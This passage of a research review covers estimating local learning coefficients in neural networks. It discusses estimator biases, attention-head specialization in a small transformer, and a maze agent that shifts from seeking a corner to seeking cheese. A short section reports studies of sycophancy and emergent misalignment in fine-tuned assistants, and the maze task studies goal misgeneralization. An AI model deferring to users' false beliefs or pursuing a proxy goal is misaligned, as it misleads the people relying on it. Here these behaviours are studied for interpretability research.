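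Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, provide a different test. They developed an algorithm that computes the coefficient exactly for models with two parameters, provided that the loss is equivalent to a polynomial in a suitable sense. They applied it to small networks that reuse the same weights in every layer and whose units raise their inputs to a fixed power, and they compared the results with SGLD estimates. For units that square their inputs, they found:

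| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every estimate Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues obtained, including those for higher powers, was too low. They used the same settings throughout and note that SGLD is sensitive to them. The settings may explain much of the error. With a step size of 0.00001, a weight that had no effect on the loss would drift only about 0.3 from its starting point in 10,000 steps, while the localization strength of 1 would allow a spread of about 1. The chains were probably too short to reach the edges of the flattest valleys, and the valleys become flatter as layers are added.

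The estimates in the table are in the right order, but some of those across the full set of tested powers are not. With two layers, the exact coefficient is 0.188 for cubing units and 0.150 for units that take the fourth power, but the estimates are 0.081 and 0.093. Of the 45 pairs that have different exact values and an estimate for each, three come out in the wrong order. In each of these three, the larger exact value is 25% to 40% above the smaller. So a badly tuned sampler can get most of an ordering right even when some estimates are off by more than half.

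*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives bounds that can partly check estimates for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. The bounds match the known coefficients when the network has a single input, but can be too high when it has more. An estimate well above the bound must be wrong, but the bound can't be used to detect estimates that are too low, as SGLD's were in the two-parameter models.

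None of these tests covers weight-refined LLCs. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that researchers have had no exact values to compare them with and suggest that their algorithm could supply some by freezing all but two weights of a larger network.

### Networks that are still training

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their estimates are accurate, because they don't have true values for language models to compare them with. They place more trust in the order of the estimates. If one attention head has a higher estimate than another, they expect its true weight-refined LLC to be higher too.

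Cai criticizes estimates made in the middle of training, because the loss at w* is the wrong baseline to subtract if the network is not yet at a minimum. Cai trained five small networks to recognize handwritten digits and calculated the estimates with different baselines. The last row of the table uses a method that needs no baseline.

| Loss subtracted | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
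| Loss at the current weights (the usual choice) | −3161 | 253 | 373 |
| Lowest loss recorded along the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Lowest loss recorded at the end of training | 4322 | 503 | 91 |
| None (corrected variance) | 1385 | 180 | 228 |

The usual estimate is negative at epoch 1 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), which is meaningless because an LLC can't be negative. More worryingly, between epochs 40 and 100 the usual estimate rises by almost half, while the two alternatives with a different baseline fall, so whether the network appears to become more or less complex depends on which loss the researcher subtracts as the baseline.

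The table shows that a trend between checkpoints can't be taken at face value if the network was still improving at the earlier one. But the alternatives also have faults, because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be too low, and a baseline from the end of training counts later improvements in the loss as complexity. The table therefore doesn't show that the usual estimate is wrong at epoch 100, when the training loss had already fallen to 0.016 and could fall little further.

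The variance method also follows from the gamma distribution, whose variance is λ/(nβ)². Multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)² gives λ without a baseline, as Toru Imai proposed in 2019. In practice, each loss comes from a small batch, and differences between batches inflate the variance. Cai corrects for this by evaluating the same weights on several batches, measuring the noise and subtracting it. At epoch 40, noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected figure.

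This doesn't solve the local-minimum problem. When the loss is linear in the weights, the usual method gives a negative number and the variance method gives a positive number of the same size, and both depend on how far the localization lets the chain travel. The late rise in the corrected variance also disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss, so Cai presents the corrected variance as a diagnostic for a particular scale of localization, not as an LLC.

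Wang and colleagues defend making these estimates during training because, whatever the estimates measure, they have repeatedly provided a useful signal about how networks develop. That record justifies using them to find changes worth investigating, but not treating the difference between two checkpoints' estimates as a number of bits.

### Agreement with curvature and ablation

Wang and colleagues had no true values to check their estimates against, so they compared them with other measures on the same two-layer language model. One was the trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature of the loss over all directions. It separated some types of attention head and marked some of the same stages of training, but it was noisier and missed one stage boundary. Late in training, the LLC of the whole model mostly stopped rising while the trace kept rising. On code, the traces were too noisy to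 interpret. A related quantity, the trace of the Fisher information matrix, gave a similar but noisier curve.

The rank of the Hessian is more closely linked to the LLC in theory, since half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC. But computing the rank requires a threshold below which a curvature counts as zero. Wang and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on this threshold and considered them inconclusive.

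They argue that agreement between the Hessian trace and the LLC is meaningful because the two calculations are different. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, whereas SGLD uses first derivatives at many points. This makes a shared numerical error unlikely, but the bias example suggests another reason for agreement. A direction in which the loss is ca² contributes nβc/(2nβc + γ) to the estimate. When γ is much larger than 2nβc, this is approximately nβc/γ, which is proportional to the curvature. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the approximation holds in every direction where c is well below 3.3. If most directions are that flat, the estimated LLC is close to a rescaled Hessian trace, and their agreement is little evidence that the estimator captures what distinguishes the LLC from curvature.

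Ablation is a more independent comparison. It disables a head's output and measures how much the loss rises, so it changes the network's activations (the values it computes for a given input) rather than its weights. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the output with zero, its average, or the output for a different input. The last method ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the weight-refined LLC did, though some heads stood out more clearly in one measure than in the other. Ablation takes less compute but has no comparable theory behind it. The agreement supports the ordering of heads within one model, but not the sizes of the estimates.

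Wang and colleagues also trained three more copies of the model from different random starting points. The curves for the heads were very similar across copies, and groupings based on the first copy mostly carried over to the others. However, some copies lacked the period in which the whole model's LLC falls. Researchers can attribute a difference between models to a change in data or objective only if it is larger than this variation between copies.

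### Safe and unsafe comparisons

Two estimates are most comparable when they come from fully trained networks with the same architecture, data and sampler settings, because many of the biases then push both estimates in the same direction. If one estimate is much higher and stays higher when the researcher changes γ, nβ and the step size, that is reasonable evidence that the true LLC is also higher. Attention heads of equal size within one network can be compared in a similar way, though the estimate will still be too low for a head whose weights matter only for rare inputs.

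Estimates from different studies can't safely be compared, because the settings vary even within one project. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments, with localization strengths of 1 or 5 and chains of 400 to 2,000 steps. Smaller changes can matter too. When Wang and colleagues raised nβ from 23 to 30, some apparent stage boundaries moved by up to about a thousand training steps, and they thought the new setting was a more likely cause than the new data sets they were testing.

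Comparing estimates across architectures, or across components of different sizes, is also risky. Rescaling a ReLU network's layers without changing its output leaves the exact LLC the same but changes the localization penalty, which measures distance in weight space. Furman and Lau found that such rescaling left estimates unchanged only when they adjusted each weight's step size appropriately.

Comparing estimates across data sets can mislead even when the network and the settings stay fixed, as the example with p shows. The estimate may be higher on one data set because the network uses more information there, or only because the relevant inputs are more common or the loss is steeper on them. This ambiguity affects any attempt to isolate a goal by comparing levels where the coin is always at the right end with levels where it is not.

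Even a reliable ordering would not settle the simplicity argument about goals. Unless two goals have exactly the same training loss, predicting which one a Bayesian learner would favor requires knowing how much their LLCs differ, and the size of that difference is the part of the estimate that researchers trust least.

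## What have restricted coefficients revealed inside language models?

In the most thorough test of refined LLCs so far, Wang and colleagues used them to work out what the attention heads in one small language model do and how each head came to do it. The model is a transformer with about 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. It is "attention-only", meaning it lacks the blocks of ordinary neurons that larger models have between their attention layers. Hoogland and colleagues had trained it for an earlier study, running 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, to predict the next token from up to 1,023 earlier ones.

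### What the heads do

At each position in a text, an attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, gathers information mainly from those with the largest weights, and passes it on. A label such as 1:6 gives the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

Wang and colleagues also investigated what each head does with a method that doesn't use LLCs. They replaced the head's output with its average over the data, searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most, and checked what kind of pattern those tokens belonged to.

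| Type | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | attend to the token just before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | attends almost entirely to the current token |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram, matched pairs | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | close brackets and quotations, or complete pairs such as "neither … nor" |
| Other multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | complete common sequences of tokens |

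A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have other tokens in between, such as "prevent … from". A head that predicts multigrams has to store each one separately, whereas induction follows a general rule that works even for names that never occurred in training. Suppose an article has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and now reaches "Ada" again. A previous-token head has already marked the earlier "Lovelace" as following "Ada". An induction head finds the token with that mark and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word.

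The labels are rougher than they look in the table, because each head is labeled with the pattern that explains the largest share of its tokens. Matched pairs explain 98% of the tokens for head 1:5, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7. The researchers read examples to settle the unclear cases.

### Grouping the heads by their curves

Wang and colleagues estimated the weight-refined LLC of each of the 16 heads at many points in training, which gave one curve per head. The curves start out similar and then separate. A standard clustering algorithm, which groups curves that lie close together, produced groups that largely matched the types in the table.

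In layer 1, the first division separates the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. Dividing the layer into four groups puts 1:3 and 1:5, the two heads for matched pairs, in a group of their own. The other four multigram heads split into two groups of two, though the examples of what they predict show no obvious reason for this. The groups in layer 0 match the types of head less closely. The first division there puts 0:0, a multigram head, with the previous-token and current-token heads. This may reflect a real difference in how 0:0 developed, since it spent part of its training attending to the spaces between words.

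Among the layer 1 heads, those that had memorized more multigrams tended to end with a higher weight-refined LLC, while the induction and bracket-matching heads ended with a lower one. One would expect this if the LLC measures how much information a head holds, because a long list takes more information to specify than a short rule. However, the comparison involves very few heads. The multigram count also includes only the distinct patterns among the 1,000 tokens each head affects most, so it measures the variety of the head's most important work, not everything the head has stored.

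The clustering is also weaker evidence than the neat match suggests, because each layer had only eight curves. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye, since the usual statistical guides did not work well with so few curves. The groups mostly carried over to the three other copies of the model, which is better evidence. The exceptions included a previous-token head classed as a current-token head in one copy and a current-token head that did not stand out in another.

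### Two induction heads and code

Measured on the training text, heads 1:6 and 1:7 end training with nearly identical weight-refined LLCs. Measured on computer code from GitHub, both stand out from the multigram heads in their layer, and 1:6 ends with a much higher LLC than 1:7. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 had specialized in the kinds of repetition common in code. To check, they disabled each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. The predictions that worsened most without 1:6 more often involved punctuation and special characters.

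The curves on code also suggested that the two heads formed at different times, with 1:7 several thousand steps ahead of 1:6. The researchers tested this without LLCs, by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. The difference shows how much the model gains from having more text to look back on. When they disabled 1:7, the gain appeared at about the time the curve for 1:6 peaked, and when they disabled 1:6, it appeared when the curve for 1:7 peaked.

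Restricting the data without restricting the weights revealed much less. Wang and colleagues computed the LLC of the whole model on children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and text in several human languages. The resulting curves looked like the original curve shifted up or down. Only programming languages produced a clearly different shape. So a well-chosen data set may not be enough to reveal a specialized part of a network if the measurement covers all the weights.

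In these curves, the LLC was highest on abstracts in mathematics, followed by computer science, physics and economics. A steeper loss on mathematical text could produce this order at a finite tolerance, so the order may not reflect differences in complexity.

### A circuit for nested brackets

The same study led to the discovery of a previously unknown circuit, a group of heads that work together. Wang and colleagues suspected that as the two layers began predicting complicated multigrams together, some heads would lose some of what they had learned about simple ones. To isolate the simple multigrams, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the data distribution for a refined LLC. A head's LLC on this distribution reflects what the head has learned about patterns that a one-layer model can predict.

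Starting in the third of the model's five training stages (around step 6,500), this LLC fell in the layer 0 multigram heads while it rose in layer 1. The fall was unexpected because disabling the layer 0 heads harmed multigram prediction throughout training. The researchers suggested that these heads had begun to shift from predicting simple multigrams to preparing information for the multigram heads in layer 1.

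Examples of individual predictions fit this account. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", but by the end of training it mattered mostly for brackets, much like head 1:5. Predicting "ago" after "years" moved from head 0:0 to head 1:0. Composition scores also rose together for the multigram heads of the two layers. These scores use the weights to measure how strongly a later head reads from the part of the network's memory that an earlier head writes to.

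The most direct test was path patching, which isolates the influence of some heads on another. It had three steps:

1. Run the model with the outputs of the layer 0 multigram heads replaced by their averages, and record what head 1:5 produces.
2. Run the intact model on the same text, but substitute the recorded output for that of 1:5.
3. Compare the loss with that of the intact model. Any increase must come from information that 1:5 normally receives from the layer 0 multigram heads, because everything else is unchanged.

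On artificial sentences with nested brackets, the substitution began to raise the loss at about the point in training where the LLC curves had suggested a change of role. With unnested brackets, the effect was small by the end of training, which makes sense because matching a single pair requires less coordination.

The researchers used the refined LLCs to decide which heads to examine and when, but a falling curve could not by itself show that the heads had started to pass information to 1:5. The causal evidence for that comes from path patching.

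### The dependence on training history

Wang and colleagues stress that with only the final LLCs, they could not have grouped the heads with confidence or seen the link between induction and code as clearly. Two heads can end at the same LLC after very different histories, and a whole curve gives much more to compare than the final value.

The curves consist mostly of estimates from the middle of training, which are the hardest to interpret. Even if these estimates are distorted, the curves can be used to group heads by function, as long as heads with the same function have similar distortions. But similar distortions wouldn't justify a claim that one head is more complex than another. Outside researchers usually have only a model's final weights, so they can't use the curves, which were the part of the method that worked best.

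### Susceptibilities in the same model and larger ones

Baker and colleagues returned to the 3-million-weight model, sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets, and computed the susceptibility of every head to every token. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds combinations of heads whose responses vary together and ranks them by how much of the variation they explain.

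The first component explained 95.3% of the variation in layer 0 and 99.1% in layer 1. It reflects a response shared by all the heads, which is broadly positive for tokens that end a word and negative for spaces and tokens that begin one. Baker and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it recovered the induction circuit. Heads 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 had positive values and the other eleven had negative ones, the same division that Wang and colleagues had found by other means. With random signs, a given component would match that division in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. The result held in all four copies of the model. A third component was related to brackets, though less clearly.

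This is good evidence that susceptibilities can reveal a real mechanism without researchers specifying it in advance. But such a mechanism may account for only a small part of the total response. Induction is useful in almost any document, yet its signal is tiny compared with the shared response to word boundaries, so a mechanism that matters only in rare situations would probably be harder to find.

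In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Andrew Gordon and others at Timaeus, the research group behind much of this work, applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They removed the response common to all tokens, then grouped 780,000 tokens in context by the similarity of what remained. This produced 510 clusters, which often reflect a token's function rather than its identity. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics. Different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign share a cluster. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their members.

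Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for the smaller one. *Towards Spectroscopy* warns against reading too much into the match rate, since each token belongs to only one cluster but can activate several features. The comparison also cannot show whether the unmatched clusters are patterns that the autoencoders missed or products of the clustering method.

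The tokens in each cluster from Pythia-14M were still grouped together when the researchers recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, whereas random sets of tokens were not. But when the researchers searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models presumably recognize more patterns, so the method is probably missing some of them, perhaps partly because sampling is harder in a space with more dimensions.

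### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

All of these results come from inferring structure in a trained model. Wang and Murfet asked whether the same measurements could predict the effect of changing the training data. If the second principal component links the induction circuit to particular tokens, giving those tokens more weight in training should help the circuit form, and giving them less should hinder it.

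They computed susceptibilities for much of the original training data and selected the tokens with large negative values on the second component. Many of these were repetitions, such as a rare biological term from its second appearance onwards. They then trained models from scratch, multiplying the loss on the selected tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, where 1 leaves training unchanged. They trained four models for each factor.

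| Weight on selected tokens | Effect on the induction circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | almost no induction heads; susceptibilities to repeated phrases about ten times smaller |
| 1 | usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | forms earlier than with a weight of 1 |
| 4 | forms earlier and more strongly, often with three induction heads |

The previous-token heads in layer 0, which supply information to the induction heads, followed a similar pattern. The effects were in the predicted direction in every condition.

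A researcher who already knew about induction heads could have guessed that ignoring repeated phrases would prevent the heads from forming, and could have found those phrases with a simple search, so the experiment is more valuable as a check on the measurement. The susceptibilities identified the relevant tokens, and changing the weight of those tokens changed the mechanism, so the association found by Baker and colleagues was not merely a correlation. Wang and Murfet also used the approach to influence which of two rules a network learned for classifying brackets, which is more like choosing between goals.

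Most of this evidence comes from Timaeus, and much of it from one architecture trained on one kind of text. Replications by other groups would make the findings considerably more secure.

### When specialization lowers the LLC

A network can become less complex as its parts specialize. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) showed this with a simpler model in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*. They trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50, and tracked the ordinary LLC of the whole model, not refined LLCs of the heads.

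In the first few hundred steps, the model learned to sort and its LLC rose quickly. The LLC then stayed roughly constant for a while, with both heads handling overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, the heads split the numbers into separate ranges, and the LLC fell. Urdshals and Urdshals interpret this division as a simpler solution. The LLC still fell when they removed weight decay, a common technique that pushes weights towards zero, so weight decay cannot be the only cause.

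The link between the division and the fall in the LLC is less certain. The LLC also fell, though by less, in a version with only one head, where no division is possible, so some other simplification must be involved, at least in that case. During the division, the original model's loss fell on lists like those in training but not on lists whose numbers were closer together, so the lower LLC did not come with better performance on unfamiliar data.

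The sorting result is consistent with the work on attention heads. In the language model, the LLCs of the multigram heads also rose at first and later fell, as the heads settled into narrower roles. Specialization can mean storing more patterns, which raises the LLC, or dropping work that another head now does, which lowers it. When complexity rises or falls, a network's internal organization may therefore have changed, but finding out how requires examining the network itself.

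### Models after post-training

The models discussed so far learned only to predict text or sort lists. Questions about goals matter more for models after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published refined LLCs for refusal, sycophancy or emergent misalignment in such models, or for reward models, which score an assistant's answers during training. Researchers have studied these three behaviors with other methods, and some of their findings suggest where a refined LLC could be useful.

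Sycophancy is the tendency to defer to a user's opinion even when it is wrong. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël examined eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In ten of them, he traced the behavior to the dominant directions of a single weight matrix. Shrinking the strongest direction made the model less sycophantic, and amplifying it had the opposite effect. That matrix would be an obvious place to measure a weight-refined LLC.

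Refusal may be harder to trace to particular components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse harmful requests, using three models with eight or nine billion weights. The training method and the architecture each affected how the models computed refusal. A component that matters for refusal in one model may therefore be the wrong one to choose in another.

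Emergent misalignment offers the closest parallel to the simplicity argument about goals. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain, such as risky financial advice, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* presents evidence that models can learn to give bad advice only in the narrow domain, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. It is not yet known whether the general solution also has a lower LLC. Researchers could investigate this by estimating the LLCs of both solutions on the same fine-tuning data.

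*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads by their connection to misaligned answers and finds that three of the top five locations recur in every fine-tuned model. Those heads could serve as components in such a comparison. But varying the training schedule may not be enough to produce two clearly different solutions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), different learning schedules produced no meaningful alternative minima, and the degree of misalignment depended mainly on how low the training loss had fallen. If one solution fits the fine-tuning data better, the preference for it might be unrelated to its LLC.

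### Why "specialized to code" does not describe a goal

Head 1:6 is specialized to code in the sense that, as far as the estimates can be trusted, its weights hold more information relevant to predicting code than those of 1:7 do. This specialization concerns the inputs on which the head is useful, not the outcome the network pursues. Both induction heads contribute to accurate prediction, which training rewarded whether the text was a program or a novel.

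The same problem would arise in an assistant whose behavior does raise questions about goals. Suppose we computed a refined LLC for Noël's matrix, using conversations in which the user states something false. A high value could mean that the matrix helps recognize the user's opinion, stores the correct answer, or determines which of the two the assistant gives. Only the last is objective-related computation, meaning whatever in a network determines which outcome it pursues. An honest assistant also needs the first two, but the refined LLC would combine all three in one number.

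Noël's intervention is more informative on this point, because changing the matrix shifts the assistant's answers towards or away from the user's opinion. Disabling an induction head makes the model worse at predicting repeated text, but doesn't make it pursue anything else. To connect a component's complexity to a goal, researchers need a network whose goal can change while it keeps its skills, and a measurement that responds to the change.

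## Does the coefficient rise when an agent changes what it pursues?

In the closest experiment so far, a small agent first learned to head for the corner of a grid and later for a piece of cheese, and its estimated LLC rose sharply at the change. Chris Elliott, Einar Urdshals and colleagues, most of them at Timaeus, report this in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (January 2026, revised in November). They first had to extend singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers.

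### Regret in place of loss

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is the record of one complete run through the task, and its return is the total reward, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. If R(w) is the expected return of an agent with weights w, and R_max is the highest expected return the network can achieve, the regret is

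G(w) = R_max − R(w).

Regret is zero for an optimal policy and positive for any other, so it can replace the loss in the definition of the LLC.

The free energy formula requires a further step, because a Bayesian learner works with probabilities and a reward is not one. The researchers use a principle from control theory that treats a cost as the negative logarithm of a probability. The factor exp(−nL) in the posterior then becomes exp(−nG), where n is the number of trajectories.

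### Why past experience needs reweighting

A language model's training text stays the same whatever the model predicts, but an agent's data depend on its actions. The average regret over trajectories from early in training therefore estimates the regret of the policy the agent had then, and it can be badly wrong for another policy.

Suppose an episode consists of one choice between going up, which has a regret of 0, and going right, which has a regret of 1. The old policy went up 80% of the time, so its recorded trajectories have an average regret of 0.2. A candidate policy that goes up only 40% of the time has an average regret of 0.6. We can calculate this from the old data by multiplying each trajectory's regret by an importance weight, which is the candidate's probability of producing the trajectory divided by the old policy's. Trajectories that go up get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and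 those that go right get 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 × 1 = 0.6.

For longer episodes, the estimate is

G_n(w) = (1/n) × the sum over trajectories τ of [q_w(τ)/q_old(τ)] g(τ),

where q_w and q_old are the probabilities of τ under the candidate and the policy that produced it, and g(τ) is the regret of that one trajectory. The probabilities that belong to the environment are the same in q_w and q_old, so they cancel. Only the action probabilities remain, and the learner can calculate those without knowing how the environment works.

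### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem is that the free energy formula still holds with the regret estimate G_n in place of the loss. A low LLC can therefore make up for a higher regret when data are limited, which matters for whether training favors simple goals. The theorem also justifies using the same LLC estimator as before.

The theorem requires that no possible trajectory has negative regret. In other words, no run can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position. This rules out lucky outcomes. If an agent can take a gamble that pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, the best expected return is 0.5, and winning has a regret of −0.5. The condition holds if every action has a fixed result and the network can represent an optimal policy. Under an optimal policy, every trajectory then has a regret of exactly zero, since the average is zero and none can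 be negative. The estimated regret therefore has no random error at the optimum. (Edmund Lau found an error in the first statement of this condition, and the November version corrects it.)

Regret has to be measured against the best return from the same starting position. An agent that starts next to its goal can earn more than the best average return over all starting positions, so measuring regret against that average would make some regrets negative.

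If a minimum is not optimal, the theorem also requires a condition called relative finite variance. When a nearby setting is compared with the minimum, the average squared difference between single weighted trajectories must stay below a constant times the difference in regret. This ensures that the random error in the estimated difference shrinks as the setting's regret approaches the regret at the minimum. Optimal policies meet this condition automatically, but it has to be checked for other minima.

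The condition can fail when policies behave differently but have the same regret. Suppose an agent always goes to the corner, the cheese is somewhere else, and many routes to the corner have equal regret. If a small change to the weights makes the agent take a different route, the trajectories change but the regret does not, so the squared difference is positive while its upper limit is zero. The formula for sampled data may therefore not apply to such an agent. The LLC estimates are meant to reflect a version that uses the exact regret G instead of the estimate, and that version does not need the condition.

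The theorem also assumes that the policy depends on the weights through analytic functions, which are smooth enough to equal their power series. The network in the experiment has ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. More importantly, the theorem concerns a Bayesian learner, while the agent learned by gradient descent. The researchers used the theorem to predict that regret would stay level for a while and then drop suddenly, with the LLC rising at each drop.

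### The cheese-in-the-corner task

The original task, from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), was designed to produce goal misgeneralization. A mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training levels, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes to the corner earns nearly as much reward as one that goes to the cheese. The parameter α is the share of levels in which the cheese can be elsewhere.

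At α = 0, the agent had no reason to distinguish the cheese from the corner, and it learned to go to the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. More surprisingly, agents trained in the standard way still misgeneralized until α reached about 10%. Those agents did well when the cheese was in the corner and were good at reaching the corner on other levels, so they could still navigate a maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that a small α may not be enough because returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that fails on 5% of the levels therefore loses at most 0.05 on average, and imperfect training may never remove a loss that small.

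The change from pursuing the corner to pursuing the cheese was gradual. When the researchers moved the cheese around a fixed maze, agents trained with a higher α reached it at a larger share of positions. An agent can therefore behave as if it pursued the cheese when the cheese is in some positions and the corner when it is in others.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* simplifies the task by removing the inner walls, which leaves an open grid of 11 × 11 cells. With probability 1 − α, the cheese is in the top-left corner, and with probability α it can be in any cell. The mouse can start in any other cell and moves up, down, left or right. The discount factor is 0.98, so the mouse earns 0.98^(T−1) for reaching the cheese on step T, which is 0.83 on step 10 and 0.68 on step 20. There are only 121 × 120 = 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions,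 so the researchers could calculate the regret of any policy exactly.

The agent is a convolutional network, a type designed for images, and it receives the grid as a picture. Its published layer sizes imply roughly 200,000 weights. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it.

The experiments mostly used values of α between 0.4 and 0.7, far above the level at which misgeneralization disappeared in the original task. These agents therefore go to the corner only temporarily during training.

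### Three phases

The policy began as a random choice among the four directions, then typically passed through three phases:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are.
2. The mouse takes a shortest path to the corner, and passes through the cheese if a shortest path allows it.
3. The mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is.

A mouse in phase 1 also ends up in the corner, but it wastes steps by walking into walls. If it starts in the top row, half of its moves are upwards and have no effect, so it takes twice as long as necessary on average. In phase 2 it stops wasting steps, and its path begins to depend on the position of the cheese. When the cheese can be anywhere, a phase 2 mouse reaches it in about 29% of levels, the ones where the cheese is above it, to its left, or both. The mouse moves right and down when necessary only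 in phase 3.

The researchers detected the phases from behavior alone, without using the LLC. A policy is a list of 58,080 probabilities, four for each combination of positions. They counted an agent as being in a phase if the distance between its list and one that fits the phase exactly was no more than 15% of the greatest possible distance. Lowering this cutoff to about 8% changes the time between entering phases 2 and 3 by at most 25%, but lengthens the time between entering phases 1 and 2 by up to 43%. With a cutoff above 16%, the rule misclassifies some phase 1 policies as phase 2. The boundaries are therefore approximate, though the order of the phases is clear.

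Some agents skipped phase 2. The researchers trained 14 or 15 networks for each of twelve combinations of α and the discount factor. When the discount factor was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the networks went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. Some networks also did this when the discount factor was 0.98 and α was 0.7. An agent can therefore learn to seek the cheese without first learning an efficient route to the corner.

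The discount factor matters because it determines how much wasted steps cost. A simple formula predicted when networks would move from phase 1 to phase 2, with an error of at most 9.1%:

training steps = −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − discount factor).

With α at 0.6, this gives about 740 steps for a discount factor of 0.97 and 990 for 0.98. The lower discount factor reduces the value of delayed rewards more, so the agent gains more by no longer walking into walls.

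### The estimates by phase

For the LLC estimates, the researchers trained 25 networks with α at 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, because most networks pass through all three phases at these settings. The detection rule found all three phases in 23 of the 25 networks. At several points in each phase, the researchers estimated the LLC of the whole network with an SGLD variant that adapts its step sizes. They ran five chains of 6,000 steps, with nβ at 1,000 and a localization strength of 200. Each step used fresh trajectories from the policy being sampled, which avoids the extra noise of reweighting old ones.

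| Phase | Behavior | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation | Average regret added by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 | 0.03 |
| 2 | to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 | 0.13 |
| 3 | to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 | 0.33 |

(The last column is the mean estimate divided by nβ.)

The estimated LLC rose about fourfold between phases 1 and 2, and more than doubled again between phases 2 and 3. Within a run, it rose rapidly at about the same time as the regret dropped. The researchers had predicted this pattern, which they call "opposing staircases". The norm of the weights, which measures their overall size, rose steadily from about 70 to 77, so the jumps in the LLC do not simply reflect larger weights.

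The estimate rose when the agent switched from heading for the corner to heading for the cheese. But the agent's skills also changed, because it had to learn to move right and down and to choose a direction from the relative positions of the mouse and the cheese. The estimate had already risen by almost 100 between phases 1 and 2, when the mouse still went to the corner in most levels but took a more efficient route.

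It is unclear whether the target changed between phases 2 and 3. We could describe a phase 2 agent as pursuing the corner and collecting cheese on the way, or as pursuing the cheese but able to move only up and left. The second description is plausible because the agent reaches the cheese in every level where those two moves are enough. If we accept it, the agent pursued the cheese all along and only became better at reaching it. The total rise in the LLC fits both descriptions, so we cannot attribute it to a change of goal alone.

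### Does the estimate just follow performance?

An agent with a higher return can lose more return when its weights change, which could raise the estimate even if complexity doesn't increase. This is a serious concern because the table shows that the agents sampled in phase 3 had, on average, 0.33 more regret than the trained agent. Under the rules of the task, the best possible expected return at these settings is about 0.86, so the sampled agents lost more than a third of the trained agent's return. An agent that follows phase 2 perfectly, by heading for the corner, has a regret of about 0.37, so the typical agent sampled near a phase 3 solution did almost as badly.

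The exact LLC is defined in the limit where the allowed excess regret shrinks to zero, and these samples are far from that limit. The average estimate also has a ceiling of 1,000 times the trained agent's expected return, because the return cannot fall below zero. This ceiling is about 490 for a perfect phase 2 agent and 860 for a perfect phase 3 agent. That is a rise of about 75%, while the mean estimate rises by 160%, so the higher ceiling may explain some of the rise in the estimate, but probably not all of it.

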